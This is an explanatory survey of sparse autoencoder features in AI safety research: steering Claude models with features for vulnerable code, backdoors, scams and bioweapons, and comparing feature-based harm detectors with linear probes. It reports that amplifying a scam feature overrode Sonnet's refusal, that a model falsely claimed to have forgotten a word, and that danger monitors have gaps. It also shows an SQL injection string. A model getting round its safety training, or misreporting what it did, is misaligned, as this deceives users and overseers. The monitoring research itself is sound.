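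The flaw comes from how C stores text. "Hello, World!" has 13 characters, each taking up one byte, and C adds a final byte with the value zero to mark where the text ends. The function `strlen` doesn't count this end marker, but `strcpy` copies it, so the normal program adds 1 to the length before it reserves memory. Without that 1, the copy overflows the reserved space by one byte.

The missing `free` causes a memory leak because the program never releases the memory it reserved. The missing line break only affects how the output looks.

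Both flaws are real, but they would do little damage in this program. The greeting is fixed, so an attacker can't control what the program copies. Memory allocators often round requests up, so the extra byte may well land in unused space. The leak ends when the program exits a moment later. An ordinary functional test would probably pass, because the program still prints the greeting. The same mistakes would be much more serious in a server that copies messages from strangers and runs for months.

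The example is good evidence that the feature can affect the code, since the model introduced a classic memory error when the researchers raised a feature they had already linked to vulnerabilities. But Templeton and colleagues show only one program and do not report how often the effect occurs. The effect is strong if the model makes this error in 90 of 100 attempts with the feature clamped and 2 of 100 without, but weak if the figures are 10 and 5. Even with a weak effect, a researcher could find an example as striking as this one.

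Clamping any feature to 5 times its maximum might also make the model produce more mistakes of every kind. It could then leave out the 1, the line break and the `free` without any particular tendency towards vulnerabilities. One could test this by clamping unrelated features equally hard and counting the flaws in the resulting programs, but the group published no such control for this feature.

The group also showed no case in which lowering the feature made vulnerable code safe. Developers would want that effect, but it doesn't follow from the finding that raising the feature made code worse. A model that can be steered into omitting a necessary byte may not have learned to add one in a harder case.

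### Inventing, ignoring and fixing errors

Templeton and colleagues tried steering the code error feature in both directions. They first gave the model a correct version of the function that adds two numbers and asked it to add 1 and 2. When they clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum, the model produced an invented error message about Python being unable to add two whole numbers, instead of the answer 3.

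When given the version with the misspelt variable, the model normally predicted, correctly, that Python would report an undefined name. When the researchers clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the answer 3, as if the mistake were not there.

That second result shows a risk of trying to make code safer by turning down a feature for danger. The steering left the program just as broken and made the model's prediction about it wrong. A programmer who asked such a model to check the code would have been worse off than without the steering.

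In a third test, the group kept the feature at −5 times its maximum and added `>>>` to the end of the prompt, the marker Python displays when it is ready for a new line of input. This changed the model's task from predicting the output of existing code to writing code, and the model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly.

Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature is deeply connected to the model's understanding of bugs. They also call the result delicate, because it depended on the details of the prompt. This is the closest the study comes to correcting code with a feature, and the mistake was an obvious spelling error, with the correct spelling in the line above.

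### Backdoors, scams and biological weapons

Clamping the backdoor feature made the model write a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it. The model added helpful comments and used variable names such as `socket_backdoor`, so anyone reviewing the code would notice the backdoor. The feature thus seems to make the model write about backdoors in the form of code rather than hide one.

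Anthropic found similar features for dangers outside programming. One (34M/25499719) responds to text about developing biological weapons, such as altering a pathogen to spread more easily. Another (34M/15460472) responds to scam emails. Sonnet normally refused when a user asked for an email requesting money, but setting this second feature to 10 times its maximum made it write an urgent appeal for a million dollars. Steering can therefore undo a model's safety training as well as support it, which matters if outsiders can access the model's activations.

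A feature that responds to harmful content can also help a model refuse harmful requests. When asked how to make methamphetamine, Sonnet began its refusal with the word "cannot". Anthropic examined which features led to that word, and the largest estimated contribution came from a feature that responds to drugs, violence, credit card theft and abuse.

Templeton and colleagues do not find it surprising that such features exist, since the model learned from text full of deceit and crime. They say that many of the features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them are. This caution is fair because their evidence is a collection of chosen examples. Those examples also leave open whether features are better than the simpler methods that already existed.

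### Features against directions from a few examples

Researchers could steer models before SAEs came along. A common method takes some texts that contain a concept and some that don't, and subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations often strengthens the concept in its output. The direction can also serve as a simple linear probe.

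The researchers compared this method with their features in seven cases where one or two examples had been enough to find a feature and steering with that feature had already worked. They built a direction from the same examples, adding suitable negative ones where they had used only positive ones. They then adjusted the steering strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsense and raising it when nothing changed.

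In two cases (gender bias and agreement), the simple direction steered the model about as well as the feature. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), it had no useful effect. The group also looked at the texts that most strongly activated the simple directions, but could not tell from them what any of the directions represented.

The comparison behind the five-out-of-seven result favoured features in two ways. First, it included only cases where feature steering had succeeded. A case where the simple direction worked and the feature failed could not have been among the seven, so we can't infer from the result which method succeeds more often in general.

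The simple method also had very little data. The difference in activations between one piece of code with an error and one without reflects the error, but also everything else that differs between the two texts, such as their length, subject and last word. Averaging over more pairs partly cancels out these accidental differences. If they are random, averaging over 100 pairs reduces them to about a tenth of their size in a single pair. The SAE had already learned its directions from an enormous number of activations, so researchers only needed the examples to identify the right one.

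Templeton and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they did not search steering strengths systematically, and they expect that with more examples the other methods may match or outperform features. Collecting a few hundred examples is not very difficult for an important and well-known danger such as vulnerable code. The group had a labelled dataset of such code, but did not include the unsafe code feature among the seven cases.

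The better argument for SAEs is that they can help researchers find dangers nobody has thought to label. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a model cannot do while the word is still in its input, and Sonnet claimed it had. Among the features active just before this answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095). When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. They had not expected that feature to matter, so they would not have thought to build a probe for it. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers can then search it for any number of concepts with a few prompts each.

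This example also relies on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) described the steering experiments on Sonnet as "qualitative" and followed them with measurements, starting with features related to social bias.

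## What can be concluded when a feature for danger is active, or silent?

Anthropic's unsafe code feature responds to discussions of vulnerabilities as well as to vulnerable code, so when such a feature is active, someone still has to find out why. An inactive feature is also ambiguous, because either there was no danger or the feature failed to detect it.

### One flaw in three conversations

SQL injection is a common vulnerability in programs that use a database. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the flaw arises when a program pastes a user's text straight into a query:

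`query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as their name, the condition becomes true for every row and the database returns all its users. The safe version sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

Suppose a model has a feature for SQL injection, and a line of code with that flaw appears in three conversations. In the first, the user asks what SQL injection is. In the second, the user pastes in a program containing the line and asks for comments. In the third, the user asks for a function that looks people up by name. The feature could be active in all three, but its activation would mean something quite different in each.

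| Conversation | What the model does | What the active feature means |
|---|---|---|
| Security lesson | Writes the flawed line and warns against it | The subject is SQL injection, and an alarm would be false |
| Code review | Points out the flaw | The model recognised the user's mistake |
| Code review | Doesn't mention the flaw | The activations may hold a warning that the answer leaves out |
| Request for code | Writes the safe version | The model represented the risk and avoided it |
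| Request for code | Writes the flawed line | The model wrote a vulnerability, and an alarm would be right |

Representing a danger, recognising it and doing something dangerous are different. A model represents SQL injection if its activations carry information about the concept. It recognises the flaw if that information depends on whether the code is really vulnerable. It does something dangerous if it presents vulnerable code to the user as safe.

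An active feature is direct evidence only that the model represents the concept. The feature shows recognition of a flaw only if it is active on the flawed line and inactive on the safe version. To show that the feature predicts dangerous behaviour, a researcher has to give the model many requests for code and count how often the result is vulnerable when the feature is active and when it isn't.

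Knowing who wrote a token helps a little. If the feature is active on a program that the user pasted in, the model didn't write the flaw. But the model writes the flawed line itself in both the lesson and the last request, and only the rest of the conversation distinguishes the two cases. A monitor could check for other features, such as one for warnings. It could also use the danger feature as a first filter, which takes little compute, and have a second model judge the full conversation when that feature is active.

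### What a label leaves out

A label based on a feature's strongest examples tends to seem more accurate than it is. Cunningham and colleagues found that their labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen passages alone than on a set that included the strongest examples. Their features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

Even if a label fits every passage where a feature is active, the feature may still miss other passages that contain the concept. Templeton and colleagues tested for what they call specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something slightly different.) A monitor also needs sensitivity, meaning that the feature is reliably active when the concept is present.

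If a feature is active on 300 of 1,000 vulnerable functions and on 20 safe ones, about 94% of the functions it flags are vulnerable. Anyone who reads its strongest examples will therefore find the label "vulnerable code" convincing. But its sensitivity is only 30%, and the 700 missed functions never appear among the examples, which come only from places where the feature was active. To find the misses, a researcher has to start from code already known to be vulnerable.

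*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured the precision and recall of SAE features for the first letter of a word, a concept with clear right answers. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a large open collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have precise first-letter features that missed many words. Those with many active features tended to miss fewer words, but their first-letter features were also active on words that start with other letters. No SAE had features that performed as well as a linear probe trained on the same activations.

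### Features that read and features that write

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe a feature's encoder weights as reading from the residual stream and its direction as writing to it. Labels based on text describe what the feature reads, so they don't show how the model would change if the feature were stronger or weaker.

The logit lens is a quick way to estimate how a feature affects a model's output. A model converts its last activation into a score for every possible next token. Applying the same conversion to the feature's direction gives a list of the tokens whose scores the direction raises most.

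In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used such lists to distinguish input features from output features. A feature's input score is high if the tokens that activate it most strongly are also on its list. To get the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how strongly the model favoured a token on the list. They did this for 100 features from each layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

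Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it more made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

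Researchers who choose features by what activates them may therefore choose ones that steer poorly. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average number of listed tokens in a short continuation rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. That test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list. On AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering methods, the filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of the larger model and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

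Liu and Deng tested how features affect a model's output. They chose features whose favoured tokens formed a coherent group, set each feature to zero on a passage where it was active, and measured the change in the score of its top token. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger than for a control feature of matched size. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models favoured a coherent group of tokens.

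Some features instead affect where the next layer's attention step gets its information. When Liu and Deng removed features they had identified as attention specialists, the relevant attention values typically changed at least nine times as much as when they removed a control feature. A label drawn from text does not describe this role.

Both studies measure effects on single tokens or on attention in the next layer, but code is often vulnerable because of its overall structure, such as a missing check. A feature that made the model omit checks might favour no particular token and so get a low output score. The unsafe code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from the middle of the model, where Gemma's features scored low on both measures, yet clamping it changed the program. A feature with a low score may still have an effect, which is a reason to test for one directly.

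### Tracing harmful requests to refusals

An activation at one layer doesn't show what caused it or what it led to. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that tries to identify both, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

The group first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons in Haiku's MLP layers. This model keeps the original attention patterns. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original values, an "error node" makes up the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. For a given prompt, the group calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token. These contributions form an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to the output.

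Their introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, and the group tested it on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made it answer "Sacramento".

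The group traced refusals in the same way. When a user asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the graph led from features for the danger of mixing these chemicals to a more general feature for harmful requests, and then to features for refusing. The group found evidence that fine-tuning creates the general feature by combining features for particular dangers that the model learned in pretraining.

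Tracing can show what activated a feature and what the feature then affected. In the SQL example, a graph for the lesson might show the feature promoting warnings, and a graph for the request might show it promoting the safe version of the query. If the model wrote the flawed line, the graph might show that the feature was active but contributed nothing. A monitor that recorded only the feature's strength could not distinguish these cases.

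However, Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so tracing a refusal to answer a question about chemicals doesn't show that the same features are responsible when the model refuses to write malware.

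### Concepts without a feature

The simplest reason for no danger feature to be active is that the SAE doesn't have one for that danger. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. They also found that rarer concepts need a larger SAE before they get a feature. This is a problem for safety, because a type of attack that seldom appears in the training text is among the concepts most likely to be missing.

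Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four current SAE designs, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the true directions each recovered.

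In the more realistic version of the test, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a good reconstruction. The best design recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most frequent. Language is less random than these artificial data, so the percentages may not apply to real models. But the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the concepts in them.

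Concepts without a feature can end up in the reconstruction error, and the size of that error is a poor measure of their importance. A concept that is weakly present on one token in a million hardly affects the average error, so training may not produce a feature for it, even though it could determine whether the model writes a safe query or a dangerous one. A linear probe can detect such a concept because it uses the whole activation.

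### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes a single concept has several features. As SAEs get larger or sparser, a general feature tends to split into narrower ones. For example, a "mathematics" feature might split into features for algebra, geometry and so on. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training a simple classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding another feature clearly improved the classifier, they counted that feature as part of a split.

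A feature for vulnerable code might split into separate features for SQL injection, buffer overflows and weak encryption. A monitor that tracked only the buffer overflow feature would miss the other two kinds of vulnerability. The split is manageable as long as someone finds all three features, because the monitor can then track them all.

Chanin and colleagues also found a worse problem, which they call feature absorption. One SAE had a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with "s". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead and had absorbed the information about the first letter.

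The group confirmed this by editing the features. The "short" feature's direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main feature's did. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the group first took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

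The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and that both concepts are present at strength 1. With one feature for each, the strengths add up to 2 and the penalty is 2λ. The SAE could instead learn a feature that points halfway between the two directions. At a strength of √2, this feature alone reconstructs the activation exactly, and the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever the word is "short".

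Absorption occurs when one concept always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny SAE on artificial data with four concepts, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept appeared only with another, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the narrower one and left the two unrelated concepts intact.

Dangers have the same structure, since every SQL injection flaw is also a vulnerability. A general feature for vulnerable code could be inactive on SQL injection because the SAE has a good feature for SQL injection. A researcher who tested the general feature only on buffer overflows would not notice this. This extrapolates from spelling, but the calculation above doesn't depend on what the concepts are about.

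The group found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of open ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, but changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. The group's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features were completely off and one other feature clearly took over. The counting method also works only up to layer 17 of 26 in the smaller Gemma model, because it requires evidence that the absorbing feature affects the spelling. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, avoids that limit by measuring absorption from the directions and strengths of the features.

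### Different runs, different features

Whether a concept gets a feature also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the same layer of a small Pythia model with the same data in the same order, but from different random weights. It counts a feature as shared if the other SAE has a counterpart with similar encoder weights and a similar direction. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

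Many of the features that only one of the two SAEs learned made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had nothing similar. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, on average about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. So if a search of one SAE finds no feature for a danger, training another SAE might produce one.

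*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, offers some reassurance. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because this study used a different model and a looser test for a match.

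The features that almost never reappeared had much less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did less harm than removing stable features, even when the group removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. They mostly responded to superficial patterns, and 39% of their labels contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. They also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, which suggests that each SAE divides that region differently.

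The reassurance is weaker for rare dangers because Gerasimov and colleagues averaged importance over ordinary text, where a feature for an unusual exploit would rarely be active. Such a feature could look unimportant in their test but be essential to a security monitor.

### Good scores from random networks

The usual measures of whether a new SAE is better than an old one have a serious weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it has no learned concepts to find.

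For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features and then used each label to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, particularly among larger models. As a control, the group replaced each word in the model's input with fresh random noise, so that even repeats of the same word differed. Scores then fell almost to the level of guessing.

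This is probably because a random network still treats the same word similarly each time. An SAE can then learn features for single words, such as "trainers" or "papers", which are very easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. A label that scores well, such as "mentions of vulnerabilities", may therefore reflect the word "vulnerability" and nothing that the model has learned about insecure code, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

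Random weights in the SAE itself make little difference to benchmark scores either. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge. A gain of a few hundredths on such benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a new SAE design has found more of the model's concepts.

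### Remedies

Several newer designs change how an SAE keeps its features sparse. TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. They recovered 43% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. But Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent from one training run to the next than older SAEs that use the penalty, so the better coverage may come with less stability.

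Matryoshka SAEs train small sets of features inside larger ones, and each set has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This is meant to preserve general features that would otherwise split or be absorbed. In the artificial data, these SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately frequent directions but lost some of the most frequent ones, and the total recovered stayed within the 7 to 9% range.

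Two SAE designs build in relationships between concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with small groups of them. Both papers measure absorption with the first-letter task, and the second adds a test on families of related concepts. Spelling is a convenient test because the right answers are known, but good results on it would not show that a feature for vulnerable code has no gaps.

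Another approach is to change the training text. Anthropic's SAEs for Sonnet were trained on text without chats, so they had little opportunity to learn features specific to harmful requests from users. Training on chats, or on specialist text such as security reports, makes the relevant concepts more frequent and should make an SAE more likely to learn features for them. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself are more consistent between runs. Better data would not remove absorption, though, because SQL injection is always a kind of vulnerability.

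Gerasimov and colleagues tried to fix the instability by pooling features from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most reliably and used them as the starting point for a new SAE, which they trained briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable features. But choosing features because they reappear may discard rare ones that only a few runs find, so someone searching for dangers may do better to keep the whole pool.

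Researchers can also use several features instead of one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best way to steer a model. Features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours to the selection may help. A monitor for vulnerable code could similarly combine a general feature with features for particular flaws that the general one misses. A developer would need labelled examples of each kind of flaw to assemble and test this group.

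## Do features detect dangerous requests better than simple probes?

A developer with labelled examples of a dangerous concept can use them either to choose SAE features or to train a linear probe without an SAE. The probe takes much less compute, so SAE features are worth using only if they have some other advantage. Several groups have compared the two methods since 2024, mostly on the text of requests rather than on code that a model writes.

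### How to build a detector

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and has a few hundred harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, some of them about ordinary biology. To build a detector from features, the developer would:

1. Run every prompt through the model and the SAE, and record each feature's strength on each token.
2. Pool the strengths over the tokens, so that each prompt has one number per feature. Max-pooling keeps the highest strength anywhere in the prompt. A simpler option is to use only the last token, because the model's attention steps have by then gathered information from the whole prompt.
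3. Choose features, by comparing each one's average pooled strength on harmful and harmless prompts and keeping those that differ most.
4. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, which gives each chosen feature a weight.
5. Set a threshold on harmless prompts that played no part in the fitting, so that the detector flags only a small share of them.

The classifier adds up the weighted strengths:

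score = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each m is a pooled strength, each w is a weight and b is a constant. Logistic regression then converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a feature for dangerous pathogens has weight 0.5, a feature for spreading something through the air has weight 0.8, and b is −3. A history question about the plague might have pooled strengths of 4 and 0, for a score of −1 and a probability of 27%. A request with strengths of 4 and 3 would have a score of 1.4 and a probability of 80%.

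*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses much the same method with 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. It puts near-duplicate prompts together in either the training set or the test set, so the detector can't succeed by memorizing training prompts. It chooses the threshold with a target of flagging at most 5% of benign prompts.

A linear probe applies the same kind of classifier directly to the raw activation, which is a few thousand numbers, usually taken at the last token. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't affect it.

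Features may work better than a simple probe because they give the classifier fewer inputs. If the harmful training prompts happen to be shorter than the harmless ones, a probe with thousands of inputs can learn to detect short prompts. A classifier limited to 20 features, each about one concept, has fewer such accidental correlations to learn, so it should do better on out-of-distribution prompts, which differ in kind from those in training.

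### Rare dangers and false alarms

Any detector of rare events can produce mostly false alarms, however it works. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous, and a detector catches 90 of them. The share of its alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on its false positive rate, the share of safe outputs that it flags.

| False positive rate | Safe outputs flagged | Dangerous outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
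|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

The usual scores don't show this. The F1 score, for example, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangerous outputs caught. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous outputs and flags 1% of safe ones has an F1 of about 94% on a test set that is half dangerous, but under 2% on the million outputs above.

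AUC depends only on how the detector ranks outputs, not on how rare the dangerous ones are, but a high AUC can still mislead because it doesn't show how errors are distributed. With a million safe outputs, an AUC of 0.999 means that an average of about 1,000 of them rank above each dangerous output. The AUC would be the same whether these errors were spread evenly across the dangerous outputs or concentrated on a few, with the detector excellent on the rest.

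Checking whether a detector is good enough also takes a lot of safe data. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would raise no false alarms on 4,000 safe prompts about two times in three, so a test of that size could not be used to reliably distinguish it from a perfect detector.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. If 1% of the safe outputs in the example came from conversations like these, they would add roughly 3,000 to 4,000 false alarms. Running a more careful check on the flagged outputs reduces this burden, but it can't catch dangerous outputs that the detector missed.

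### An early result in favour of features

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Anthropic, October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested both methods on prompts related to biological weapons. (Dictionary learning is the broader family of methods that includes SAEs.) They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on a "human" set. They used activations from the middle of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data to improve their biology features.

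With max-pooling, features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the human set, Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts that the group had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for raw activations. Supporters of features had hoped for this kind of advantage, because a concept should stay the same when the language changes.

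The SAE behind that result was trained on a mix with 90% biology text, so someone had already chosen which danger to target. The group also trained a classifier only on the SAE's reconstruction error, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on features or raw activations, so the relevant information was also present outside the features. The group suggests that shrinkage leaves a small remnant of each feature in the error.

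The group asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It also said that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when accuracy matters more than the specific benefits of features.

### New jailbreaks and new languages

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more direct test of the hope about out-of-distribution prompts. They studied detectors of harmful intent in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Harmful intent means that the user is asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

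The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to stop a model from refusing, for example by telling it to play a character without scruples. The team also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution ones.

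The linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. No single feature from the original SAEs fitted the training prompts well. Detectors with about 20 features fitted them and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the out-of-distribution prompts. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

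To check whether the SAE was losing information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstructions and compared them with a probe on the original activations. The AUC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

Because the linear probe was almost perfect, features could at best have tied with it. The result is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks, where both methods make mistakes. It does show that the SAEs lost information useful for a task developers care about. Smith and colleagues couldn't determine why. The SAEs may have lacked the right features, or "harmful intent" may be a mixture of so many concepts that no short list of features, however good, would capture it.

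*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a much wider range of tasks and also found that features often performed worse on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. The feature was not active at all on the French phrase.

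This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result on translated prompts, but the Anthropic classifier could use many features at once, so when one feature missed a language, others may have detected the request. The two groups also used different models and SAEs. Features can evidently work across languages, but a developer has to check whether the ones in a particular detector do.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled examples

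Features might still be the better choice when good training data are hard to get, such as when a developer has only a few examples of a new kind of attack or has labels that are often wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these conditions on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They used Gemma 2 9B for most of the work and Llama 3.1 8B as a check.

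Someone who trains dozens of detectors on features and reports whichever does best on the test data will sometimes beat the probe by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose detectors as a practitioner would. They trained five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, picked the best one for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data. They repeated this with feature-based detectors added to the options. If features are useful, the second round should have higher scores.

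With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based detector scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding features slightly lowered the average test score. The group then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding features didn't meaningfully improve the average score at any setting. To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped up to half the labels at random. They compared features directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels can't reliably show which detector is better. Features did no better than logistic regression.

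Most of the tasks in these averages have nothing to do with danger. Features did beat simple probes on some tasks, but a developer can't easily know in advance which ones. The lowest share of positive examples was also 5%, far above the one in 10,000 in the example with a million outputs.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used far fewer positive examples. They trained several kinds of detector, including linear probes and feature-based ones, on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. Keeping all the legitimate emails, rather than cutting them down to match the number of spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best detectors by 0.045 on average. In a similar test on dishonest answers by a model, the gain was 0.055. On spam, adding one artificial example written by a language model for each real one helped about as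 much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding ten or twenty for each real one made the detectors worse on average.

Spam is a simple concept, as the two researchers point out, and the same advantage may not hold for a subtle danger. Still, the results weaken one argument for features, because a developer with only a few real attacks may not need an SAE to make good use of those examples. The developer will usually have plenty of normal conversations to use as negative examples.

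### A fair comparison for long prompts

The disagreement between Anthropic and its critics was partly about pooling, which combines activations from across a prompt. Evidence of danger can appear anywhere in a long prompt, and a detector that reads only the last token may miss it. Max-pooling takes each feature's highest activation across all the tokens. This suits features because each one has its own meaning, so a high maximum for a pathogen feature means that pathogens came up somewhere in the prompt.

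Unlike features, the individual numbers in a raw activation have no meaning on their own. Max-pooling takes each number's maximum across the prompt, so it may combine values from different tokens into a list that never occurred at any single token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore argued that Anthropic's comparison used too weak a baseline, because it max-pooled the raw activations as well as the features.

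They measured how much this matters. Features read at the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooled features beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. The group then pooled the raw activations too, using a small attention step that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, and allowed both methods to use either pooling or the last token. Features then won on only 8.7% of tasks. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing a detector that read the whole prompt with one that read only the last token.

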